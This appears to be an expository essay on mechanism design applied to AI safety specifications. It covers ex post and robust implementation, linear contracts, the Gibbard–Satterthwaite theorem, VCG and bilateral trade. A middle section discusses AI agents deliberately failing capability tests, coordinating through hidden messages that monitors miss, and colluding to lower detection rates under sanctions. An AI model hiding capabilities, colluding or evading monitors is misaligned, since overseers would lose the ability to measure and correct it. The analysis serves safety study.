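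The designer cannot choose a different outcome on a different type space, because f depends only on payoff types. Repeating the argument for every person and every combination of payoff types gives all the inequalities that ex post incentive compatibility requires.

Bergemann and Morris prove the same equivalence for a wider class of problems that they call separable. These include problems where the designer has fixed who gets what but may choose any payments, as long as people's utility rises one for one with money. For each combination of the others' payoff types, the designer can charge Ana what she would pay if she were certain of that combination. These payments make honesty best for her against every combination. The designer can set Ben's payments the same way, and because neither cares what the other pays, both sets of payments can be used at once.

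If the payments have to balance, Ana's payment is Ben's income, so payments that keep her honest may give him a reason to lie, and the equivalence fails in some cases. It can also fail without payments, when F(θ) contains several outcomes that more than one person cares about.

For example, suppose an AI must put every home with a dialysis machine on one of two protected power contracts, A or B, and leave every other home on the ordinary supply. Regulators forbid it to choose at random. Both contracts keep the machine running, so either meets the specification. One will be cheaper for the household, and only the power company knows which. The company always earns more from B. The table gives each household's gain.

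| Household | Cheaper contract | Dearer contract | Ordinary supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a machine | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Without a machine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under an ex post rule, the household reports whether it has a machine and the company reports which contract is cheaper. If A is cheaper, the rule has to give A to a household with a machine, because a household facing B would do better to deny having one. For the same reason, the rule has to give B if B is cheaper. But then the company will always report that B is cheaper, so no ex post rule satisfies the specification.

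Yet the AI can satisfy it by letting the household choose among A, B and the ordinary supply. A household with a machine picks whichever contract it thinks is more likely to be cheaper. Even if it considers the two equally likely, it expects to gain 1.5, which is more than 1. Every household with a machine therefore chooses a protected contract, whatever probabilities it assigns, and the AI doesn't have to ask the company anything.

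The choice between A and B now depends on the household's beliefs. A social choice function would not allow that, but a safety specification usually does, because it accepts a set of outcomes. Engineers who looked only for ex post rules might therefore give up on a specification that they could meet. (If the regulators allowed a coin toss between A and B, an ex post rule would exist in this example, but Bergemann and Morris's result is that the equivalence fails in general.)

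The guarantee still depends on how people deal with uncertainty. A household that judged each option by its worst result would choose the ordinary supply, which always gives it 1, and would lose its protection.

### When nobody can count on the others' honesty

An ex post rule makes honesty best only if the others are honest. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, ask when people will report honestly without taking that for granted. In one of their examples, I people share a public good. Each person's benefit from it depends on their own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. Under suitable payments, person i's best report is

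θᵢ + γ × (the total amount by which the others understate their types).

Types lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can misreport by more than 1. The best response to errors of that size is off by at most γ(I − 1). If everyone knows this, their best responses are off by at most (γ(I − 1))², and so on. With three people (I = 3) and γ = 0.3, the bound is 0.6 after one round of reasoning, 0.36 after two and 0.006 after ten. It approaches zero, which rules out every report except the honest one. With γ = 0.6, the bound never shrinks, and Bergemann and Morris prove that no other mechanism would do better.

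The reasoning needs no beliefs about types, but everyone has to be rational and know that the others are. If γ is zero, honesty is a dominant strategy, so even that knowledge is unnecessary. An ex post rule must also exist. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that when people hold several pieces of information that matter to others, the only rules that qualify without using chance are typically those that always give the same outcome.

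### Worst cases and small errors

Avoiding assumptions about beliefs can reduce a seller's revenue. In the painting auction, the seller gave up 16.6 on average by using the second-price rule instead of side bets. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely offered a justification for accepting such a loss in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (2007). Their seller knows how likely each combination of values is but knows nothing about what bidders believe about one another, and judges an auction by its average revenue under the least favourable beliefs. Under a regularity condition on the values, no auction does better by this standard than the best dominant-strategy auction. Another auction may earn more under some beliefs, but not under all of them.

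Zhou (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about votes between two options without payments. If the designer is unsure what voters believe about one another, dominant-strategy voting rules such as generalised majority voting are the best choice. A designer who has good evidence about beliefs and cares about average results will not be persuaded by this argument, but it is more persuasive for safety, where engineers already judge a system by its worst case.

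In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) consider a designer who is only slightly unsure what each type believes. They start with an assumed belief π for each type and require honesty to be best under π and under every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on π and ε on any other belief. This requirement is Bayesian incentive compatibility when ε is 0 and ex post incentive compatibility when ε is 1.

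In many cases, it makes all the difference. Let s stand for everything Ana doesn't know, such as Ben's value, and let D(s) be the rate at which her gain changes as she starts to exaggerate her type. If D exists, honesty can be best under π only if the average of D under π is zero. A large gain from lying in one state can offset a large loss in another. Now consider the belief that puts the extra weight ε on a single state s. Honesty can be best under this belief only if

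(1 − ε) × (average of D under π) + ε × D(s) = 0.

The first term is zero, so D(s) must be zero as well. The same holds for every other state, however small ε is. The designer can no longer use a loss in one state to offset a gain in another.

Lopomo and colleagues prove a version of this that does not require payments to vary smoothly with reports. They assume instead that types form a continuum and that the possible beliefs of different types overlap, as they do when everyone's belief lies near the same starting point. If the auction is also monotone in bidders' types, it must be ex post incentive compatible.

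The result does not cover the auction with side bets, where bidders who value the painting at 60 and at 80 have very different beliefs, even after a small error. A bidder has much to lose by lying, so a small error does not make lying attractive. Lopomo and colleagues find that a seller can still extract nearly all the gains from trade if the possible beliefs of different types are distinct enough. Small doubts about beliefs therefore matter most when people who want different things might believe the same things. That seems normal among users of an AI system, since two households with different needs for power may have read the same news about their neighbours.

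### Unknown actions

The designer may also be wrong about what people can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a firm that hires a contractor and knows only some of the contractor's possible actions. The firm assigns no probabilities to the others. It can observe only the output, and it judges a contract by the lowest average profit the contract could bring.

Suppose the firm knows of one action, which produces output worth 1,500 and costs the contractor 100 in effort. If the firm offers a third of the output, the contractor can earn 500, or 400 after costs. The contractor may know of a better action, but will choose it only if it also leaves at least 400 after costs. The payment is therefore at least 400 on average, and since the firm keeps twice what it pays, its average profit is at least 800.

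Now suppose the firm offers a bonus of 500 for any output of at least 600. The known action gives both sides the same payoffs as before. But if the contractor has a shortcut that produces exactly 600 at no cost, the contractor takes it and earns 500, leaving the firm with 100. Under the one-third contract, the shortcut would have earned the contractor only 200.

If the contractor's share is α and the contractor can get V from the known actions under that contract, the firm's guarantee is V(1 − α)/α. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one.

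The proof starts with a graph of payment against output for any contract. The firm knows only that the contractor's choice pays at least V on average. The worst such choice for the firm lies on the edge of the region that the contract makes possible. A straight line touches the region at that point and lies on or above the payment curve everywhere. If the firm uses this line as its contract, the contractor can get at least as much as before from the known actions, and the firm's guarantee is at least as good. The line may include a fixed payment, but that doesn't affect what the contractor chooses, so the firm can drop it and keep the money.

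This result is strong given how little the firm knows, and it suggests that an AI agent's incentive should rise in proportion to what its owner wants, without targets. But Carroll's contractor can surprise the firm only in how they produce the output. The firm measures the output correctly and cares about nothing else. The theorem doesn't cover an AI agent that falsifies the figures or does damage that the figures leave out. The guarantee also concerns an average, so it allows occasional disasters.

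### AI agents as participants

So far the AI has been the mechanism and people have been the participants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) reverses these roles, with AI agents as the participants and a human designer writing the rules.

An agent's type has four parts: the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. The designer knows none of these for certain. The agent sends a report, the mechanism replies, and the agent then receives its private information and acts. It gets its own payoff from the result plus a reward that depends on its report, its action and the state of the world. The reward can be minus infinity, which effectively forbids the action.

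The main assumption is that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. An agent that speaks French and Japanese can fail a Japanese test on purpose, but an agent that speaks only French can't pass it. An agent can therefore pretend to be another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can pass.

With this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle. The designer need only consider mechanisms in which the agent reports its type honestly and then takes the recommended action. The proof resembles the earlier argument with Ana's broker. An AI agent that can pass for a weaker type could already send any message that type can send, so lying to the broker gives it no new options.

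Reporting honestly and following the recommendation must be better for the agent than lying, disobeying, or doing both. Even if an agent gains nothing by misreporting its type and then following the recommendation, it might still gain by misreporting and then doing something else.

The designer in this framework may know very little about the agent, but still has a finite list of all the actions that any agent might take, which Carroll's firm lacks, and is unsure only which of them this agent can perform. The designer also evaluates outcomes using probabilities for the agent's possible types. Bergemann and colleagues do not seek "robust full implementation", which in Bergemann and Morris's earlier work means that every equilibrium gives the right outcome, whatever the participants believe. They consider it important and leave it for future work. One of their results for several agents uses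 the agents' beliefs about one another, in the spirit of Crémer and McLean, and they suggest that this result might motivate mechanisms that depend less on such details.

### Can sanctions make compliance dominant?

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the bolder proposal of surrounding capable AI agents with institutions that monitor, reward and penalise them. The researchers expect training to be an unreliable way to control such agents. A "governance graph" would set out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalised and how to review the evidence. The researchers say this would make compliant behaviour "dominant across contexts".

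We can test that claim with a little arithmetic. Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, monitors catch a violation with probability d, and the sanction costs the agent S. Monitors also wrongly punish a compliant agent with probability e. An agent that goes by its average payoff will comply if

(d − e) × S ≥ g.

Suppose an agent gains g = 10 from a violation. If monitors catch d = 50% of violations and never punish compliant agents, a sanction of 20 is enough. If monitors catch only 2% of violations, the sanction has to be 500. If they also punish 1% of compliant agents, it has to be 1,000, and compliant agents lose 10 each on average.

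For compliance to be dominant, the inequality must hold whatever the other agents do. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on g and a lower limit on d − e that apply in every situation. But d may depend on the other agents, who might help hide a violation. If they can bring d down to e, no sanction is large enough. Pierucci and colleagues describe agents that coordinate through hidden messages that standard monitors miss. They also argue that capable models may develop goals that their developers can't detect, in which case the developers don't know how much an agent would gain from a violation or lose from a sanction.

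The agent's decision also depends on what it believes about d. Suppose that g is 10, the sanction is 100, and monitors catch 20% of violations and never punish the innocent. An agent that knows this expects to lose 20 in sanctions if it breaks the rule, so it complies. An agent that thinks monitors catch only 5% expects to lose 5, so it breaks the rule. To set the sanction correctly, the designer has to know the agent's beliefs, the kind of knowledge Wilson warned against assuming.

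Monitoring and sanctions may still reduce violations a great deal, and designers could estimate d by planting test violations and counting how many the monitors catch. That estimate would support a claim that an agent does better by complying under the conditions tested. Dominance is a realistic aim where the system can block a violation instead of punishing it. If a bank's software refuses every transfer that lacks a valid signature, an agent gains nothing by attempting an unsigned transfer, and the designer doesn't need to know g, d or the agent's beliefs. But the designer does need to be sure that the agent can't forge the signature or move the money another way.

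## Choosing one of three or more options for everyone

In the auction and rationing examples, each person got a separate result, such as a painting or a share of the power. Other decisions have a single outcome for everyone. Suppose an AI must choose a town's plan for power shortages: rolling blackouts (A), higher evening prices (B) or a cap on every home's use (C). It asks Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each represent a district, to rank the plans. It adopts the plan with the most first places and breaks ties alphabetically.

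| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | B | A |

If all three are honest, each plan gets one first place and A wins the tie. Chloe likes A least. If she puts B first instead, B wins with two votes. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use nearly the same example to introduce strategic voting.

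Ben also ranks A last, and he could prevent A's win by putting C first. But if Ben switches to C while Chloe switches to B, the three-way tie returns and A wins. Each needs to guess what the other will do, so neither has a dominant strategy.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A different way of counting would fix this example but fail in another. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that every voting procedure has this weakness. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, as did Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975.

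The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter and return exactly one option. An option is attainable if some combination of rankings makes it win. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. It is dictatorial if there is one voter whose favourite among the attainable options always wins. The theorem is then:

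If voters may hold and report any ranking, and at least three options are attainable, the rule is manipulable or dictatorial.

The proof is easiest to follow with two voters, Ana and Ben, and three attainable options. The same ideas work for more options, and induction extends the proof to more voters. It uses a device from Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The proof assumes that nobody can ever gain by lying. For any given ballot of Ana's, Ben's menu is the list of options he could make win with some ballot of his own. His honest ballot must get him his favourite option on the menu, since otherwise he could gain by lying. Ana likewise has a menu that depends on Ben's ballot.

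1. Ana's favourite is always on Ben's menu. Say her favourite is A. Some pair of ballots makes A win, because A is attainable. Keep Ben's ballot from that pair and replace Ana's with her honest one. A is on her menu, so it still wins. Ben therefore has a ballot that makes A win against Ana's honest ballot.
2. Ben's menu depends only on Ana's first choice. Suppose ballots 1 and 2 both put A first, but C is on Ben's menu only under ballot 1. If Ben ranks C first and A second, C wins under ballot 1 and A wins under ballot 2. If ballot 1 is Ana's honest ranking, she gains by submitting ballot 2.
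3. Ben's menu contains either one option or all three. Suppose Ana puts A first and the menu is A and B. By step 2, it is the same if her full ranking is A, C, B. If Ben's ranking is C, B, A, he gets B, which Ana likes least. If Ana copied Ben's ballot, C would be on his menu by step 1 and would win. She prefers C to B, so she would gain by lying.
4. The menu has the same size whatever Ana puts first. Suppose it is only A when she puts A first, but all three options when she puts B first. If her ranking is B, A, C and Ben's favourite is C, then C wins. By putting A first she would get A, which she prefers.

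So there are two possibilities. If Ben's menu only ever contains Ana's favourite, Ana is a dictator. If it always contains everything, Ben is.

Gibbard instead proved the theorem by using a non-manipulable rule to build a ranking for the whole group. He then showed that this ranking meets every condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictators (Vlek, 2009, *Allan Gibbard*).

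The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction or the uniform rule, which have far more than three outcomes and no dictator. Each person there cares only about their own share and payment, so most rankings of the complete outcomes never occur, and the proof relies on those rankings. When a whole town lives under one plan, people may rank the plans in any order, so the theorem applies.

### Any policy that ends in one outcome

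Instead of holding a vote, an AI could read meters, hold interviews or infer what people want from their purchases. Gibbard's result covers these cases too, because he proved it for every game form. If a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives everyone a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, one player can force any of the outcomes.

This follows from the voting theorem. As in the revelation principle, brokers who play people's dominant strategies for them turn the game form into a voting rule in which nobody gains by lying. The rule can still reach every outcome x that the game form could. Suppose everyone likes x best and starts with actions that together lead to x. If people switch to their dominant strategies one at a time, no switch can leave the person making it worse off, so the outcome stays x. The voting rule therefore has at least three attainable outcomes,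 so it must have a dictator.

An AI can't avoid this result by getting better at inferring people's preferences, because people can change the behaviour from which it infers those preferences. The result also applies when the outcome is a single language model for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) describes how the methods used to train such models compress many people's preferences into one reward signal.

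An ex post guarantee doesn't help either, because it amounts to strategy-proofness when people know their own preferences. A designer who knows people's beliefs may still be able to provide a Bayesian guarantee.

### Two options, or options on a line

With two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Other thresholds are also strategy-proof. An AI could keep the present plan unless two-thirds of voters want the alternative, which lets engineers favour the safer plan without giving anyone a reason to lie.

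But somebody has to choose the two options. Suppose Chloe's ranking is C, A, B, while Ana's and Ben's stay as in the table. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so whoever picks the pair can decide which option wins. Holding two votes in a row doesn't solve the problem, because the third option can then win, and a voter may gain by voting dishonestly. If A faces B and the winner faces C, honest voting ends with C, which Ana likes least. If she votes for B in the first round instead, B wins both rounds.

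Restricting the preferences people can have also avoids the problem. Suppose the AI decides what percentage of a reservoir to keep for dry months. Ana's ideal is 10, Ben's is 40 and Chloe's is 90. Their preferences are single-peaked, as in Sprumont's theorem, meaning that on either side of their ideal, they like a level less the further away it is.

If the AI took the average, 46.7, Ben could bring it down to 40 by claiming 20. The median rule picks the middle of the three reported ideals, which is 40. Ana, whose ideal is 10, can change this only by claiming more than 40, and Chloe only by claiming less, so either would move the result further from her own ideal. Ben already has what he wants. The same reasoning works whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The median also beats every other level in a majority vote, because Ben and Chloe prefer 40 to anything lower,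 and Ana and Ben prefer it to anything higher.

The rule is no longer strategy-proof if preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose Ana is a farmer who likes 10 best but prefers 90 to 40, because at 90 the government pays drought compensation. If she claims to like 90 best, she moves the median from 40 to 90 and gets her second choice of the three levels instead of her last. The AI could reject rankings that aren't single-peaked, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that this only forces people like Ana to submit false ones.

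The median rule is also hard to extend to two numbers, such as the reserve and the price of water. Taking the median of each works if the price that people want doesn't depend on the reserve. Kim Border and James Jordan showed that if it can depend on the reserve, then for a standard class of preferences, dictatorship is again the only strategy-proof rule that always adopts a combination when everyone likes it best.

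Payments can also restore honesty, as they do in the second-price auction.

### Choosing by lottery

The theorem applies to deterministic rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered two lotteries in which voters can't gain by lying. One, called random dictatorship, draws a single ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A voter has no reason to lie because their ballot either determines the outcome or has no effect. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

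Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme for ballots without ties is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's ballot or have only two possible outcomes. Strategy-proof here means that honesty maximises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their ranking. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis from ballots to game forms in general.

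Gibbard called his own examples "unattractive", and their flaws are easy to see. With the rankings in the first table, B beats both other plans in a majority vote, but random dictatorship gives it only one chance in three. The random pair does better, choosing B with probability two-thirds and C with probability one-third. But if everyone ranked A first, the random pair would still fail to choose A a third of the time. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen note that Gibbard's theorem has two consequences. No strategy-proof scheme always picks the option that beats all the others head to head when there is one, and random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof schemes that never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other.

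Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. Suppose Ana values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while Ben values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them 0.5 on average, although both would prefer B for certain. Gibbard proved that any strategy-proof scheme that always avoids such losses is an ordinary dictatorship.

The worst feature of random dictatorship for safety is that any voter's favourite can be chosen. If 1% of people want a dangerous plan and the AI draws a ballot every month, it has about a 70% chance of adopting the plan at least once in ten years.

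### Manipulations that are hard to find

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed accepting that manipulation is possible and making it hard to compute. Instant-runoff voting does this. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Working out whether any false ballot would succeed is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case as the number of options grows.

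Manipulation can still be easy in the cases people actually face. With five options, a voter who knows the other ballots has only 120 rankings to try. Conitzer and Walsh report that an algorithm often found manipulations of instant-runoff voting quickly, even with hundreds of options.

Mathematicians have also studied how often manipulation is possible. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) began this work with *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, and Mossel and Rácz (2011) extended it to any larger number of options in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. They assume that all rankings are equally likely and that the rule is not close to one that nobody can manipulate. Under these assumptions, as the numbers of voters and options grow, the share of situations in which somebody can gain by lying falls no faster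 than the inverse of a polynomial in those numbers. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

The share that their formula guarantees is less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰ for 100 voters and three options, although they didn't try to find the best bound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that manipulation is common. Friedgut and colleagues note that, under the most-first-places rule, the share of situations that any single voter can manipulate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n voters.

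Lack of information may prevent manipulation better than lack of computing power does. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. With only partial information about the other votes, the networks learned to manipulate the Borda count, which gives points for each place on a ballot. They had little success with instant-runoff voting, although a voter with full information could benefit from manipulating it. This protection would weaken if one company's AI assistants advised most of the voters and could pool what they learned.

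### What a safety specification can still demand

If a plan is dangerous whatever people want, the engineers can take it off the list. Like the households' circuit breakers, this works even if everyone lies or colludes. In real elections, too, there are sometimes candidates who can't win. Mossel and Rácz mention a dead man who received 828 votes in the 2010 New York State Senate elections. They also treat a search engine as an election among web pages, in which pages with adult content can't win in child-safe mode.

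The theorem applies again to the choice among the remaining plans. If the engineers rule out blackouts, only prices and caps remain, and majority rule between them is strategy-proof. If a dozen plans remain, the choice among them is manipulable or dictatorial, but manipulation can't bring back a plan the engineers have removed. The engineers have to set the limit without letting people's messages change it. If the town votes on which of three limits to adopt, the theorem applies to that vote too.

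Specifications that depend on people's preferences are harder. Suppose the AI must never choose a plan that most people rank last. No fixed list of dangerous plans can capture this requirement, because any plan might be the unpopular one. But the engineers can meet it with a strategy-proof rule by permanently removing C and letting Ana, Ben and Chloe choose between A and B by majority vote. At least two of them prefer the winner to the other plan, so at most one ranks it last.

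A second demand is that the AI must adopt any plan that everyone ranks first. This makes all three plans attainable, so a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship. But the dictator's favourite may be the plan that both other people rank last. In the first table, this is true of plan A if Ana is the dictator. So no strategy-proof rule meets both demands, and Gibbard's result for game forms implies that no other policy can meet them while giving everyone a dominant strategy. Choosing a rule by lottery doesn't help, because every rule in the lottery would have to meet both demands.

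The strictest specifications assign a single outcome to each combination of preferences, as a social choice function does. One example is "Choose the plan with the greatest total benefit", once the engineers have decided how to measure benefit and break ties. If such a specification can produce three or more different outcomes, has no dictator and allows all preferences, no AI policy can guarantee it in dominant strategies.

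Conitzer and Walsh describe rules that return a set of winners and are strategy-proof under some assumptions about how people compare sets. Such a rule could give an AI a set of acceptable plans, but the AI eventually has to carry out one plan, and the original theorem applies again if it uses any fixed method to pick that plan from the set.

### How much harm manipulation does

If the engineers have already excluded the dangerous plans, a successful manipulation only leads to a different safe plan. That may be tolerable, especially if it happens rarely. The evidence from instant-runoff elections is fairly reassuring. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found only six elections out of 182 in which some voters could have gotten a result they preferred by ranking a compromise candidate higher. Even when voters could study the results of an election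 held three months earlier, few seem to have voted strategically.

Theoretical estimates may also exaggerate the problem. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) reports that several other voting paradoxes are typically much rarer in real elections than a standard model of random votes predicts.

But *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) found almost no research on how common strategic voting is under instant-runoff rules outside the laboratory. Studies of two-round elections have found a substantial amount of strategic voting. Some of the harm doesn't show in the election results. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a popular candidate whom everyone expects to lose. People vote for someone else, the candidate loses, and nobody learns how popular the candidate was. Strategic voting also gives well-informed people more influence than others.

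The record of public elections is weak evidence about an AI that revises a town's plan every month. People would get far more practice at voting strategically than they do from an election every few years, and they could use software to search for lies that would benefit them. A town might accept an occasional second-best plan for evening prices, but if one option would cut power to the hospital, the engineers should remove it before the vote.

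## Payments, trade and shared information

A ranking shows which plan a voter prefers, but not how much they would give up to get it. If people can pay, an AI can ask what each plan is worth to them in money and make exaggeration expensive. Economists usually assume that a person's utility is the chosen plan's value to them minus what they pay, or vᵢ(x) − tᵢ. Under this assumption, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, because it requires that people may rank outcomes in any order, and here everyone prefers to pay less.

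### Charging people for the loss they cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, chooses the option x* with the greatest total reported value. Write V₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that everyone except person i reports for option x. Person i pays

tᵢ = maxₓ V₋ᵢ(x) − V₋ᵢ(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had if the rule had ignored person i, and the second is what they get. The payment is therefore the loss that person i causes the others. In the second-price auction, Ana's bid keeps Ben from getting a painting worth 7 to him, so she pays 7.

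Suppose a town can build a backup battery for 90, and Ana, Ben and Chloe would split the cost equally.

| | Value of the battery | Share of the cost | Net benefit | VCG charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| Chloe | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0 |

The net benefits add up to 10, so the town builds the battery. Without Ana, the total would be −30 and the town would not build it, so she pays 30 on top of her share and still gains 10. Leaving out Ben or Chloe would not change the decision, so neither pays extra.

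Honesty is a dominant strategy because person i ends up with

vᵢ(x*) + V₋ᵢ(x*) − maxₓ V₋ᵢ(x).

Person i can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to i's true value plus the others' reported values, and an honest report makes the rule choose the option that maximises that sum. Ben could block the battery by claiming a net loss of 25, but he would then pay 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

The guarantee covers only one person acting alone. If Ben and Chloe each claim a net loss of 60, the town doesn't build the battery, and neither pays anything because the other's claim alone would have blocked it. Hellwig (2021) notes in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that protection against coalitions may rule out efficient decisions even in a large population.

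### The money left over

The town has collected 120 for a battery that costs 90. If it divided the extra 30 equally, Ben would get 10. But he could raise Ana's charge to 39 by claiming a net loss of 19, and his share would rise to 13. To ensure that no one gains by lying, the town has to give the extra money to someone outside the group or destroy it.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, a rule that always makes the efficient decision in dominant strategies can't also balance its budget in every case, whatever refunds it gives.

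Two people are enough to see why. Let their net benefits from a project be a and b, and let W(a, b) be the total benefit of the efficient decision, which is a + b if that is positive and zero otherwise. When values can vary continuously, every efficient strategy-proof rule gives each person W minus some amount that depends only on the other person's report. Call these amounts h₁(b) and h₂(a). If the payments balance, the two people's utilities add up to W, so

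2W(a, b) − h₁(b) − h₂(a) = W(a, b), and therefore W(a, b) = h₁(b) + h₂(a).

W(1, 1) + W(−1, −1) must therefore equal W(1, −1) + W(−1, 1), but the first sum is 2 and the second is 0.

The loss is usually small in a large group, because the rule collects extra money only when leaving out one person would reverse the decision. If every resident's net benefit is between −50 and 50, that can happen only when the town's total is within 50 of zero. Hellwig proves that the probability of collecting any extra money goes to zero as the population grows.

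Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer who knows people's beliefs can balance the budget exactly with a Bayesian rule. But some people who know their own values then expect to lose by taking part. Hellwig proves that, with more than two people, no efficient rule that treats everyone alike can balance its budget if the designer knows that people's values are independent draws from the same distribution but not which distribution it is.

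A surplus is a fairly mild drawback for a safety guarantee. The town still makes the right decision and people still have reason to be honest, as long as the town can compel everyone to take part. It needs that power because Ben, who pays 30 for a battery worth 20 to him, would refuse if he could.

### One buyer and one seller

People in a market can refuse to trade. Suppose Ana owns a generator and would sell it for no less than c, while Ben values it at v. Each knows only their own number. The numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

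If Ben gets the generator whenever v is greater than c, the average gain from trade is 1/6. For a given v, Ana's cost c is below v with probability v, and the gain then averages v/2, so the expected gain is v²/2. Averaging this over all values of v gives 1/6.

VCG achieves this by charging Ben c and paying Ana v. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.8, Ben pays 0.3, Ana receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply the remaining 0.5. The deficit on each trade equals the gain from that trade, so the average deficit is also 1/6.

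Vickrey had shown that dominant-strategy trading rules can't in general be efficient without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even a designer who knows the traders' beliefs can't find a Bayesian incentive compatible rule that is efficient, needs no outside money and lets every trader expect at least to break even.

If two buyers' values differ slightly, the one with the higher value can always imitate the other and gain the extra value whenever this leads to a trade. Ben's expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate at least equal to his chance of trading. Under the efficient rule that chance is v, so his expected gain is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. The same argument gives Ana an average of at least 1/6. Together they need an average of at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider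 has to supply the rest. A Bayesian designer who insists on efficiency therefore needs just as large a subsidy as VCG does.

The theorem assumes that the traders' values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Its conclusion fails if Ana's cost is either 1 or 4 and Ben's value is either 0 or 3, because both will accept a fixed price of 2 whenever trade is worthwhile. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* constructs efficient rules for traders whose utility isn't simply value minus payment, partly by randomising who gets the good.

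### The best rule that relies on beliefs

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades cannot take place, and the imitation argument shows which ones. Under any incentive compatible rule, averaged over completed trades, Ben needs at least 1 − v and Ana needs at least c. Together they need at least 1 − (v − c), but each trade creates a gain of only v − c. This gain must therefore average at least 1/2 over completed trades. Under the efficient rule, it averages only 1/3.

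Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average gain per trade with the least loss in total gains. If Ana and Ben trade only when v − c is at least d, the average gain per trade is d + (1 − d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4. They then trade with probability 9/32, and the average gain, counting no trade as zero, is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum possible.

A simple bargaining game achieves this. Ana and Ben each write down a price, and if Ben's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which Ana asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 when her cost is c, and Ben offers 2v/3 + 1/12 when his value is v. If her cost is 0.3 and his value is 0.8, she asks for 0.45, he offers 0.617, and they trade at 0.533. If her cost is 0.5 and his value is 0.7, she asks for 0.583 and he offers 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

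The result depends on what the traders expect of each other. Suppose Ben wrongly believes that Ana will ask for exactly her cost, while she follows her equilibrium strategy. His best offer is then 2v/3, so they trade only when v − c is at least 3/8. The average gain from trade falls to 68% of the maximum.

### The best rule that doesn't

If the AI posts a price of 1/2 and Ana and Ben trade whenever both accept it, each has a dominant strategy of accepting exactly when the price is good for them, so neither needs to think about the other. They trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade, so the expected gain is 1/8.

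| Rule | Trade takes place when | Average gain | Share of possible gain | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | v > c | 1/6 | 100% | 1/6 |
| Best Bayesian rule | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 1/8 | 75% | 0 |

In *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (1987), Hagerty and Rogerson showed that posted prices are essentially the only dominant-strategy trading rules that balance the budget in every trade and never leave either trader worse off.

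The argument is short if the rule doesn't use chance. When a trade takes place, the price can't depend on Ben's report, or he would choose the report with the lowest price. It can't depend on Ana's report either. For any two pairs of reports that lead to trade, the pair with the higher value and the lower cost must also lead to trade. Changing one report at a time connects that pair to both of the others, so all three have the same price. The AI may draw that price at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the reports.

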